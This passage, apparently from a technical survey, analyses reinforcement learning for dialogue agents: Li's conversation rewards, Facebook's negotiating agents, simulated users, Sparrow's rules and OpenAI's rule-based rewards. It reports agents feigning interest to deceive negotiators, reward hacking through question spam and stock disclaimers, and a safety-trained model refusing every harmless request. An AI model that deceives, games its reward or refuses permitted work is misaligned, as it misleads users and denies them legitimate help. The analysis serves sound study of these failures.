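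Crowdworkers then compared the new system with the mutual-information one, with three judges per item. In 500 pairs of single replies, they preferred the new system's reply 40% of the time and the old one's 36%, with the rest ties. They judged the new system's reply easier to respond to 52% of the time and the old one's 23%. In 200 pairs of simulated five-turn conversations, they preferred the new system's 72% of the time and the old one's 12%.

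These judgements are better evidence than the turn counts, because the judges did not apply the researchers' formulas. The result on ease of answering suggests that the first reward measured something people recognise. Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), reproduces the instructions for that task, which promised a bonus to judges whose answers were consistent. If "consistent" meant agreeing with the other judges, the bonus gave each judge a reason to guess the popular answer.

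The turn counts also matter for interpreting the 72%. The old system averaged 3.40 turns before a dull reply or a repetition, so the judge probably saw many of its five-turn conversations break down. The new system's win shows that it broke down later or less obviously. It did still break down. In the paper's showcase example, the improved agents reach "I don't know what you are talking about" at turn five and "You don't know what you are saying" at turn six.

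Also, nobody talked to the chatbot. The judges read either its single replies to subtitle lines or conversations between two copies of it. Training improved both copies, so a longer conversation may owe as much to the better partner as to the better speaker, and a human user won't have had that training.

### The loop that the novelty reward missed

During error analysis, Li and colleagues found a conversation that repeats in a longer cycle. One agent asks "What's your name?" and the other answers "Daniel." The first asks "How old are you?" and the other replies "Twelve. What's your name?" The first also answers "Daniel" and, when asked its age, replies "Twelve. What's your name?" The two agents keep repeating this exchange.

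The researchers wanted each turn to add something new, but the novelty reward compares a turn only with the same agent's previous turn. In this loop, each agent repeats itself on every third turn of its own, but its consecutive turns share no words, so the reward does not capture the repetition.

The length test doesn't either. It ends a dialogue when one agent's consecutive turns share more than 80% of their words, or when a dull phrase appears, and neither happens here. The researchers had capped simulations below eight turns to limit the effect of circular dialogues. Under these rules, the two Daniels reach the cap, and their conversation counts among the longest.

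A better reward formula alone would not have fixed this. Before both the sixth and ninth turns, the last two turns are "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel." The policy receives only those two turns, so it must give the same probabilities both times. A reward that penalised repeats from further back would penalise the policy for repeating turns that are not in its state. Li and colleagues also blame the short history.

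A run-time check could guarantee that the agent never repeats itself exactly by discarding any reply identical to one of its earlier turns. That would end the loop, but the agent could still ask the same question in other words, such as "What age are you?" The check would also stop it from truthfully answering "Daniel" a second time to a user who asked for the name twice.

Larger networks trained only by imitation still fall into loops. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two models of 12 and 13 billion parameters that had no chat training, and gave them no instructions. Of 50 conversations, each started from a different opening sentence, 35 became repetitive within 25 exchanges. Models with chat training show a subtler pattern. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*,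 had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics, and found that each model drifted towards its own characteristic way of ending, largely regardless of the topic. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to exchanges of symbols. When different models debated, each made the other behave more like itself, though some had a much stronger effect than others. So even when no sentence repeats, a chatbot's behaviour with its own copy is a poor guide to how it behaves with anyone else.

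### Dullness as a list of phrases

Eight phrases cannot cover every dull reply. "I haven't a clue", for example, is as unhelpful as "I don't know". Li and colleagues argue that the network represents similar sentences by similar numbers, so a reply that makes the listed phrases unlikely should make similar phrases unlikely too. That is reasonable, but they do not test it.

The formula also depends on the imitation model's likely response, which may differ from a person's. A good question about an unfamiliar subject might well get an honest "I have no idea". A reply can also score well by dodging the question. When asked "What's your full name?", the trained system answered "What's yours?" Li and colleagues noticed that it tended to end its turns with a question, which leaves the other speaker to continue the conversation.

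Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, later rewarded chatbots directly for asking questions. These chatbots also trained by talking to a copy of themselves, and earned a reward whenever a reply contained both a question word and a question mark. A chatbot trained with ordinary policy gradient, applied word by word, soon learned to repeat one question. Crowdworkers then chatted with each system for as long as they liked. The question-repeating chatbot had the longest chats in the study and the lowest quality rating, 2.39 out of 7.

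The same reward also produced the chatbot with the highest quality rating, 3.27, when the training method adjusted the network's representation of a whole utterance as well as its choice of words. A developer could not have predicted from the reward formula which of the two chatbots would result. Saleh and colleagues hoped that combining five rewards, some of them conflicting, would make the total harder to exploit. With word-by-word training, the combination scored 13.84 out of 28 across the four ratings, slightly below the 14.27 the system scored before any reinforcement learning. With the other method, the combination scored 14.49.

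### When the test resembles the reward

Neither the reward nor the length test caught the Daniel loop, because the two measure nearly the same things. Training penalised replies likely to be followed by one of eight dull phrases, and the test ended a dialogue when one of eight dull phrases appeared. The paper does not say whether the two lists are identical. Training also penalised similarity between an agent's consecutive turns, and the test ended a dialogue when such turns overlapped. The choice of openings also relied on a dull phrase.

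The rise from 3.40 to 4.48 turns is therefore good evidence that training increased scores on the researchers' formulas. It is much weaker evidence that conversations improved, because the test probably misses any fault that the formulas miss. Length is also a doubtful sign of quality, since the chatbot that asked questions most persistently in Saleh and colleagues' study had the longest chats.

A test can measure something related to the reward without measuring the reward itself. Saleh and colleagues also trained chatbots with a penalty for toxic replies, calculated by a classifier trained on labelled online comments. To check the result, they counted swear words in replies to 10,000 messages. The share of replies containing one fell from 1.5% to less than a third of that. A chatbot that had only learned to exploit the classifier's errors could have kept swearing, so the count could have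 exposed a failure that the classifier's scores would have hidden. The count would miss insults in polite language.

### The wish for rewards from people

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written reward, such as their three formulas, "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that "ideally the system would instead receive real rewards from humans". Li's dissertation adds that this would be costly and hard to scale. Rating each turn of one five-turn dialogue for each of the 0.8 million opening messages would take 4 million ratings, and these would go out of date as the policy changed.

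Li, Monroe and colleagues next replaced the human judge with a network. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), they trained a discriminator to tell human replies from generated ones, and rewarded the chatbot with the discriminator's estimated probability that a reply was human. The discriminator kept learning as the chatbot improved. According to the dissertation, judges comparing single replies preferred this system's in 62% of cases and the mutual-information system's in 18%, a clear gain on a measure that the three formulas had barely improved. In simulated conversations of three turns, they preferred this system in 72% of cases and the other in 10%.

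The automatic test again resembled the training objective, as the dissertation acknowledges. It measured how often a separately trained evaluator misclassified a system's replies as human. The rate was 9.8% for the best adversarial system and 37.2% for a plain imitation model that picked its words at random, according to their probabilities. Li and colleagues did not conclude that random sampling was better, because they had also measured how accurately an evaluator could tell each system's replies from randomly chosen human lines unrelated to the message. Its accuracy was 95% for the adversarial system and only 68% for the sampled replies.

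## Negotiating agents and assistants trained on simulated users

Li and colleagues had to invent formulas for a good conversation, but a program can score a negotiation by adding up what each side gets. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained negotiating agents at Facebook AI Research on this kind of reward and tested them with both people and a simulated partner.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

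In each game, two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and exchange messages to agree on how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. When one player marks the deal as done, both enter the division separately, and both score 0 if their entries conflict. After ten turns, they may end the game without a deal, in which case both score 0.

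Crowdworkers played 5,808 of these games with each other, reaching a deal in 80.1% of them and averaging 6.0 points. A neural network then learned by imitation to predict both players' messages and the final division. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

For reinforcement learning, one copy of this network played 4,086 games against another. The reward for the policy-gradient updates was the learner's score minus a running average of its earlier scores. Lewis and colleagues also tried planning ahead with rollouts. Before each message, the program generated ten candidates, simulated the rest of the negotiation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected score.

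These agents cannot claim a deal in which both players get the same hat, because the code that enters an agent's final division considers only divisions that give each item to exactly one player. As with NJFun's list of allowed actions, this holds however training turns out, so it needs no testing.

### Higher scores in simulation, fewer deals with people

The simulated partner in the tests was the imitation network. The human partners were crowdworkers who believed that they were negotiating with another person.

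| System | Score with simulated partner | Score with people | Deals with simulated partner | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The drop may be due to chance, but the results with people show no sign of the gain. The paper nevertheless claims that agents trained this way outperform imitation in negotiations with humans. That is true of the games that ended in a deal, in which reinforcement learning with rollouts averaged 8.0 points and imitation 6.2. But at that average, the agent needed a deal in 59% of games to match imitation's overall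 score, and it reached one in 57.2%.

Lewis and colleagues trace the lost deals to the simulated partner. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation network than on people, who often preferred to leave with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent. The agents also began messages with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. In the crowdworkers' games, "I agree" usually came near the end and the other player rarely haggled afterwards, so a network trained on those games was likely to accept whatever followed the phrase.

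### Interest in worthless items

In one game, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. The agent offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and let the person have the rest. The person accepted, which gave the agent 10 points and the person 6.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The reward allowed this because it counted points, and feigning interest lost none. But an agent that demanded nearly everything could also have been making an ordinary opening bid. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but don't compare how often the imitation network did the same, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from training on reward.

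A developer who wanted honest negotiating agents could specify this property more easily than most, because the program contains each item's value to the agent. A rule that the agent never asks for an item that is worth nothing to it would require only a reliable way to recognise a request. The reward included no such rule.

### Drift away from English

At first, the researchers updated both copies of the network during reinforcement learning, and the agents' messages diverged from human language. The reward depended only on the final division, not on whether the messages were in English. Two agents that learn together can therefore come to use any string of words for "I want the hats", as long as both respond to it correctly.

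To limit the drift, Lewis and colleagues froze the partner, so the learner had to use messages that a network trained on human games could follow. They also made one imitation update on the human games after every four reinforcement learning updates. Some drift remained. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on people's messages. Lewis and colleagues note that this could reflect a different strategy instead of worse English.

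According to the June 2017 paper, the researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people. A private shorthand was useless for that, so they changed the training set-up and carried on. They also released the code and the data. News stories later that summer claimed instead that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented a secret language and become dangerous.

### Learning from recorded conversations

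Developers can avoid a simulated partner by using offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from recorded conversations with real people and talks to nobody during training. Saleh and colleagues mention an early example from 2019 in which Jaques and others trained a chatbot on a fixed batch of human conversations to increase positive sentiment and similar measures. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested the approach with 80 new people. One motive was safety, since developers can examine an offline policy before anyone uses it.

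The researchers put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 45,179 pairs of a user's message and a reply, after filtering out profanity and invalid input. Users could vote on replies but seldom did, so they looked for signs of approval in the text, such as laughter or a positive tone. Of 30 candidate rewards, they used the eight that best matched the votes, and conversation length was not one of the eight.

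The method builds on Q-learning, which computes the value of an action with the same formula as NJFun but uses a network in place of a table. Each action is the choice of one token from 20,000. Most tokens never appear in the log after a given conversation, so the network's values for them are guesses, and the formula then takes the highest value of any token.

Suppose that ten replies missing from the log are all worth 0, and that the network is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each by 0.5, independently of the others. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of them is 0.5 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The policy therefore favours a reply because of an error, and the inflated value also raises the estimates for the turns that lead to it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would try the reply and receive a low reward, which would lower the estimate, but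 in offline training it never tries the reply, so the error isn't corrected this way.

Jaques and colleagues limit the problem with a KL penalty that uses a pretrained dialogue model as the reference. If the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.1 and another 0.00001, their log-probabilities differ by 9.2. The second then needs a correspondingly higher estimated reward to be as attractive, so a small overestimate is no longer enough. The penalty keeps the policy away from most missing replies, but does not correct their estimated values. As a further precaution, they run the network that estimates future value several times with random parts switched off, and use the lowest estimate.

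The 80 people rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. Plain offline Q-learning scored 8.70. When the reward favoured questions, plain Q-learning produced almost only questions, such as "where did you say to me?" The best version with the KL penalty scored 12.18, still below the 16.03 scored by the dialogue model without any reinforcement learning.

The policies with the KL penalty did draw more laughter and positive sentiment from these new users than the original model had, so training raised the reward with real people, but they still rated the conversations lower. The gap was largest for diversity, and Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log had confined the policies to a few topics that had earned high rewards. A version rewarded only for avoiding repetition scored 15.48, close to but not above the original model's score. Training on real conversations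 can remove the difference between simulated and real users, but it does not make the reward a good measure of what people value.

### When a language model plays the user

A developer can simulate users by describing a customer and a task in a prompt to a large language model, then train the policy on thousands of new conversations instead of a fixed log.

The usual training algorithm is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, describe it for agents that help customers by talking to them and using software tools. One update works like this:

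1. The policy holds several separate conversations with the simulated user about the same task.
2. A program gives each conversation a reward at the end, such as 1 if the customer's booking is now correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the conversation's advantage.
4. Every token that the policy wrote in a conversation gets that conversation's advantage. The user's tokens don't count.
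5. The trainer makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. A limit, called clipping, removes the incentive to change any token's probability too much in one update.

Four conversations with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one of the four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success then gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a success counts for more when it is rare. With a clipping limit of 20%, if a token in a successful conversation had probability 0.50, raising it above 0.60 in that update does not improve the training objective any further.

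If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This is a weakness when the developer wants to eliminate a rare fault. Suppose the reward includes a penalty for asking for a password, which the policy does in one conversation in 1,000. About 99.2% of groups of eight will contain no such conversation, so the penalty will have no effect in them.

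The method also gives every turn the same credit. If the policy asks a useful question, repeats a failed search and then succeeds, both the question and the repeated search become more probable. Zhao and colleagues add credit for single turns based on the simulated user's next reaction. This credit is positive if the user confirms something or supplies a requested detail, and negative if the user objects or asks for clarification. Average success across nine sets of customer-service tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters. But the credit comes from a private label that the simulator attaches to its message. Real customers would not supply this label, and the tests also used simulated customers.

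### Gains that people noticed, and one that they did not

Language models trained as assistants are easier customers than real people. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, on customer-service tasks. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the customer. With two smaller models that had no assistant training, success was about 15 percentage points lower than with people. Much of the difference between these rates comes from who plays the customer, so no single rate measures the agent alone.

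In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether training gains carry over to real people. They trained copies of one small assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model prompted to role-play a person. Another was the same model after training to imitate the users in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two judge models scored each conversation, and the scores below are out of 100.

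| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with imitating simulator | Preferred by people over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with imitating simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The last column comes from a study in which 283 participants worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn, they compared replies from two assistants side by side and picked one. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator had gained 20 points with that simulator, but people chose it only about half the time (the 95% interval runs from 46.5% to 54.9%). They did prefer the assistant trained with the imitating simulator, though modestly.

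The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing simulator, at 88.5 and 88.7, but people preferred the second to the first 57.3% of the time. Testing with a different simulator helps, but it doesn't replace testing with people. The first assistant gained 12 points with the imitating simulator, which was not used in its training, yet people saw no improvement over the original assistant. This weakens the evidence for Phan and colleagues' agents, whose reported gains were measured with nine simulators not used in training. Each score also depends on judge models, so some of the 12 points may reflect those models' preferences.

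In the human study, the conversation continued from the preferred reply after each choice, so participants never had a whole conversation with one assistant. The result is good evidence about single replies in the middle of a writing task, but weaker evidence about properties of whole conversations.

A narrower skill, asking clarifying questions, transferred better. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before prompting an image generator. They removed up to 15 details from a full description of a photograph and had a simulated user answer the assistant's questions using the original. The reward was the share of missing details that the assistant recovered. When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. The gain came from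 better questions rather than better guesses, since the trained and untrained versions both recovered about 14% when they could ask nothing.

In a preregistered study, 76 people completed 456 sessions. Each person saw a photograph, asked for an image like it, and answered questions for as long as they wanted. With the trained assistant, their images matched the photographs significantly better, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time.

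The task may explain the difference from the role-playing result. The simulated users only had to answer factual questions about a picture, which people can do in much the same way. A person revising a personal statement may dislike the draft, change the goal or stop explaining, and a model trained to be helpful rarely imitates this well. *UserRL* (2025) also reports that its agents tended to do better with real users than with simulated ones. That test had only five users, all computer science PhD students, who mainly judged questions and guesses in two puzzle-like tasks.

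### Users who leave information out

If simulated users are too clear, one remedy is to make them less clear. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced random sentences in a simulated user's replies with a note that they were inaudible. The simulator continued as if the agent had read everything, as a person might when they think they have already explained something.

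On a set of retail tasks, an agent trained with clear users succeeded 53.9% of the time with clear users and 41.2% when about 40% of sentences were missing. An agent trained with sentences missing did no better when they were missing, at 39.2%, and did worse with clear users, at 47.1%. On booking tasks, the two agents scored 74.6% and 74.8% with sentences missing. Three training runs with identical settings had differed by up to 6.1 points, so these comparisons are not evidence that the harder training helped. M R and colleagues similarly found that training with impatient simulated users, who might stop answering, gave no clear advantage with users who did stop.

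An agent trained with one kind of user can also improve with another kind, even if it succeeds less often with them. Training with clear users raised the retail agent's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% with clear users, a gain of 7.2 points, and from 32.0% to 41.2% with users who left out sentences, a gain of 9.2 points. A developer could fairly say that training helped in both conditions, but a promise of 54% success would be wrong for users who leave things out.

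On the booking tasks, telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap but barely changed its success rate. Bao and colleagues had more success with an agent that writes down what the task requires and what is missing. These notes let the trainer compare turns from different conversations that have reached the same point. On the booking tasks with missing sentences, this agent scored 81.5%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary GRPO. However, it also had a short round of imitation training first, which the ordinary agent did not, and this may explain part of the difference.

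All of these users were simulated, and they left out information at random. Real people leave out what they think is obvious, what embarrasses them, or what they don't know the agent needs. An agent that copes with random omissions may still miss an allergy that a customer didn't think to mention.

### From the simulator to people

A property that a developer checks with a simulator holds, at best, for conversations with that simulator. To extend it to people, the developer needs evidence about how the two differ. The size of the difference can be written as δ, the largest gap between the probability of any event in conversations with people and its probability in conversations with the simulator. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. By definition,

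failure rate with people ≤ failure rate with the simulator + δ

If 1,000 simulated conversations produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% with the simulator. With a δ of 5%, the bound for people is about 5.3%. Almost all of that comes from δ, so more simulated conversations would barely lower it.

Phan and colleagues' results show that δ can be much larger. Success is one event in a conversation, and its measured rate was 63.6% with people and at least 82.4% with the commercial simulators. If those rates are accurate, δ was at least 18.8 points for that agent and those tasks. Even a perfect record in simulation would then support a bound no better than about 19% for people. A simulator with the same success rate as people could still have a large δ if it differed from them in other ways.

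Researchers are building simulators that resemble people more closely. *OdysSim* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones on 165 customer-service tasks. Its purpose-built simulator scored 93.2 for how it reacted to the agent, compared with 93.5 for people. Some of the strongest assistant models were among the least realistic overall. These scores cover only the measured behaviour, so they do not put an upper limit on δ.

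A simulator can also learn to exploit a score for realism. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to pass as human to a fixed detector. Within 75 steps, it had maximised that reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. They then retrained the detector every 25 steps, much as Li and colleagues (2017) had kept training their discriminator. With this and their other rewards, 46.2% of the simulator's conversations both stayed on task and sounded natural, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A conversation counted as natural if it passed as human on at least one of three detectors.

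Failures carry over from simulated users to real ones more easily than successes do. If a simulated user in distress draws a dangerous reply, a real person who types the same messages could receive it too, however unrealistic the simulator is. Simulators are therefore useful for finding faults with little effort before anyone is exposed to them. If 300 independent conversations with representative users produced no failures, that would bound the failure rate at about 1%, and the bound would not depend on δ.

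## Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained on written rules

Lewis and colleagues could have included a rule about honesty in their negotiating agents' reward, but they did not. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at the AI laboratory DeepMind began by dividing good conversation into 23 short rules. They asked people about each rule separately and used the answers to train a dialogue agent called Sparrow.

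Sparrow answers factual questions, and it can search Google and show the user a short passage as evidence. It is based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept.

### The 23 rules

The rules include:

- "Do not make statements which are threatening."
- "Do not build a relationship to the user."
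- "Do not claim to take any actions in the real world."
- "The agent should not repeat itself unnecessarily."

A person applying the rule on repetition would have caught the two Daniels, whose loop escaped Li and colleagues' formula.

The original model seldom produced harmful language unless a user provoked it, so the researchers had few failures to learn from. They read existing work on harmful language, wrote rules for the risks they found there, and then looked for conversations in which the model broke those rules. A legal expert helped with the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The rules on helpfulness, such as the one on repetition, came from faults the researchers had often seen. Every rule had to be short and make sense on its own, because raters would see a different one with each conversation.

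Glaese and colleagues say the list of rules is incomplete, and they looked for what it missed. They asked people to provoke the original model into any kind of harm, then searched for conversations where it did harm without breaking any specific rule. They found at least 19 among 566. In five of these the model gave advice on killing or poisoning people, and in two it failed to refer a suicidal person to a helpline.

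### From ratings to a reward

Raters did two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of two to five possible next messages. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to get the agent to break it, and then rated whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers trained on about 73,000 comparisons, a third of them from an earlier project, and collected 14,576 conversations from the rule-breaking task.

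A choice between replies is not yet a number that training can increase. The preference reward model supplies one by giving each reply a score r, such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For more than two replies, the softmax function replaces this formula.

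Adding 10 to every score leaves each probability the same, so only the differences between scores matter. This means a score can show that one reply is better than another without showing that either is acceptable. The researchers partly corrected this by letting raters mark all the replies as bad. When a rater did so, they trained the scoring model as if an imaginary reply with a score of 0 had won.

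The formula also gives the same score difference whatever the reason for a split. The difference is 1 if 73% of raters like reply A and the other 27% find it offensive, or if every rater is nearly indifferent and picks A 73% of the time.

A separate network, the rule model, reads a conversation together with one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed it. The rule is part of the input, so one network can handle all 23. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a reply is

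reward = preference score + (1/23) · Σ rule scores − penalties for length and bad formatting

The program rescaled each score by subtracting its recent average and dividing by its standard deviation, then added the scores. The researchers also used a KL penalty, with β = 0.2. Sparrow received a reward for each message, in conversations that it continued by writing both sides.

Adding the scores lets a high preference score make up for a broken rule. Suppose the rule model is always certain and correct, and Sparrow breaks a rule in a quarter of its replies. The standard deviation of that rule's score is 0.43, so a violation lowers the rescaled score by 2.3 and the reward by 2.3/23, or 0.1. A reply that breaks the rule still gets a higher reward than one that follows it if its preference score is more than a tenth of a standard deviation higher. Breaking a rule that Sparrow violates in only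 1% of replies lowers the reward more, by about 0.44, because rescaling magnifies rare events.

The finished system also generated eight replies to each message and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. This score is a preference factor between 0 and 1 multiplied by the geometric mean of the rule probabilities. A reply that scores 1 above average on preference, has a 1% chance of having followed one of the 23 rules, and certainly followed the other 22 gets a combined score of 0.73 × 0.82, about 0.60. A reply of average preference that certainly followed every rule gets 0.50, so of these two the system would show the user the reply that almost certainly breaks a rule.

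### Test results

In conversations started from 200 opening messages, raters chose Sparrow's replies more often than those of two versions of the original model that had been given instructions and examples but no further training. In a separate test of question answering, raters preferred a version of Sparrow to GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system, 63% of the time (90% interval 56% to 70%).

Glaese and colleagues report three other comparisons with the original model:

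| Measure | Original model | Sparrow | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply plausible and supported by its evidence | 61% | 78% | 1,983 and 220 replies |
| Reply true or mostly true | 63% | 82% | 100 conversations each |
| Agent trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% | 100 conversations each |

The paper gives a 90% interval of ±2.8 points for the 78%, but 2.8 points is one standard error. The 90% margin for 220 replies is about 4.6 points.

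A supported reply can still be false. Sparrow once claimed that many people had swum 100 metres in 7.88 seconds, citing a page on which 7.88 was a rating out of 10. The second row of the table comes closer to measuring truth, because some of the researchers checked the claims against other sources. However, they were judging their own system, and the questions were not designed to make it fail.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind says the original model broke rules roughly three times as often. The test covered 18 of the rules, and the paper's text does not state the number of conversations. The person who tried to cause a violation also judged whether one had occurred. Ordinary users would probably see a lower rate, since few of them try to make Sparrow break a particular rule, but a skilled attacker might achieve a much higher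 one.

The rules contributed to the improvement. When the researchers trained only on preference, raters liked the replies much more than the original model's, but rule violations became more common. Adding the rule scores to the reward reduced violations, as did adding hostile conversations to the training data, and doing both gave the lowest rate.

### Medical advice, from sentence to reward

Training reduced violations of every rule except those on medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias). The medical rule's meaning could get lost at several steps between the written rule and the reward.

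Sparrow's medical rule forbids medical advice and any "impression of medical authority or expertise". Sparrow should suggest a doctor instead, though it may answer general questions about biology and medicine. The rule is presumably meant to keep people from acting on bad advice, but it also forbids good advice, so someone who needs simple, sound advice is worse off if Sparrow obeys it.

Raters then have to apply the rule. One told Sparrow that their eye was red, watering and sensitive to light, and asked whether it could be infected. Sparrow answered that, according to the internet, it could be, but that it was only a computer program and the user should see a doctor. The rater chose "probably break", while Glaese and colleagues present the same conversation as an example of Sparrow avoiding a diagnosis. Both readings are reasonable. The training data labels the conversation a violation,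 just as it would if the agent had prescribed a drug. It also leaves out every "unsure" rating, which excludes many of the cases that would show where the rule's boundary lies.

Raters often disagreed. The researchers had two people rate each of about 1,000 conversations and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules, and 0.37 for a single general rule against harmful statements. Agreement was lower still for some subtle rules, including the one on microaggressions. Raters choosing the best of three replies agreed 67% of the time, excluding ties.

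The rule model learns from these labels. For the medical rule it had 1,168 ratings, of which 19% were violations, so it saw only about 220 examples of what counts as medical advice. In an experiment with a few hundred conversations, a rule model compared pairs in which one conversation contained a violation and the other did not, and it rated the one with the violation as more likely to break the rule in 85% of pairs. It could have done this partly through shortcuts, such as treating "I'm not a doctor" as a sign of compliance. Reinforcement learning would then encourage the phrase whether or not advice followed it, which is a form of reward hacking. When asked at the start of the same conversation what a sore eye could be, Sparrow replied that it was not a doctor and added that it had been trained not to have opinions on political, social or religious issues. Both phrases also appear in the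 hand-written examples that the model started from, so they may not have come from the reward.

Finally, the rule's score is averaged with 22 others and weighed against the preference score. Glaese and colleagues note that many of the people who chose between replies had never worked on the rule tasks and might unknowingly have picked replies that broke a rule. Someone thinking about a sore eye may well prefer a specific answer to a referral.

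Glaese and colleagues suggest two further reasons why training failed on five of the rules. Searches often turned up convincing support for replies on medical or financial topics, or even for stereotypes, and the researchers had collected less data on these rules. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the medical and legal rules each had more than 1,000 ratings, while the rule on sexual aggression, which isn't among the five, had 284.

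### Bias across many conversations

Some harms appear only across many replies. An agent that obeys the rule on stereotypes will never say that women make poor scientists, but it could still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. A rater who sees one conversation at a time would find no violation to mark.

Glaese and colleagues therefore tested for bias with sets of questions that invite a stereotyped answer. The bias score is 1 if every answer fits the stereotype, −1 if every answer goes against it, and 0 if the two are equally common. On Winogender, the score rose from 0.06 for the original model to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, which means the share of stereotyped answers rose from 53% to 55%. On a harder set, Winobias, both models were about 36 percentage points more accurate when the stereotyped answer was correct.

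The clearest change came on ambiguous questions from a set called BBQ, where the correct answer is "I don't know". The average bias score doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 and rose in 10 of 11 categories. For these questions, the score is the slant of the model's wrong answers toward stereotypes, multiplied by the share of its answers that are wrong. That share rose from 13% to 35% as correct answers fell from 87% to 65%. Dividing the scores by these shares gives a slant of about 0.38 before training and 0.29 after. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the score rose because the model guessed more often, not because its wrong answers became more stereotyped.

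A rule against guessing might have helped, and it would apply to single replies. But someone would have had to notice the pattern first, and noticing it required hundreds of questions with known answers.

### A language model as the grader

In 2024, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI took a similar approach in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, but replaced most of the human ratings with a language model's. They broke a safety policy into statements that are true or false of a reply, such as "the reply refuses the request" or "the reply uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and rules then rank replies by which statements are true of them. If the chatbot should refuse a request, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above complying.

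The total reward is

total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

where φᵢ is mostly the grader's probability for statement i, and wᵢ is a weight. A short calculation fits the weights so that, as far as possible, the better of any two replies scores at least 1 more than the worse. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

The researchers' first model trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the training examples for harmless requests had included a low-ranked refusal. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. These examples made up just 1% of its data. The researchers corrected the data before using this method as the baseline.

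Researchers on the team then rated replies without knowing which model had produced them:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

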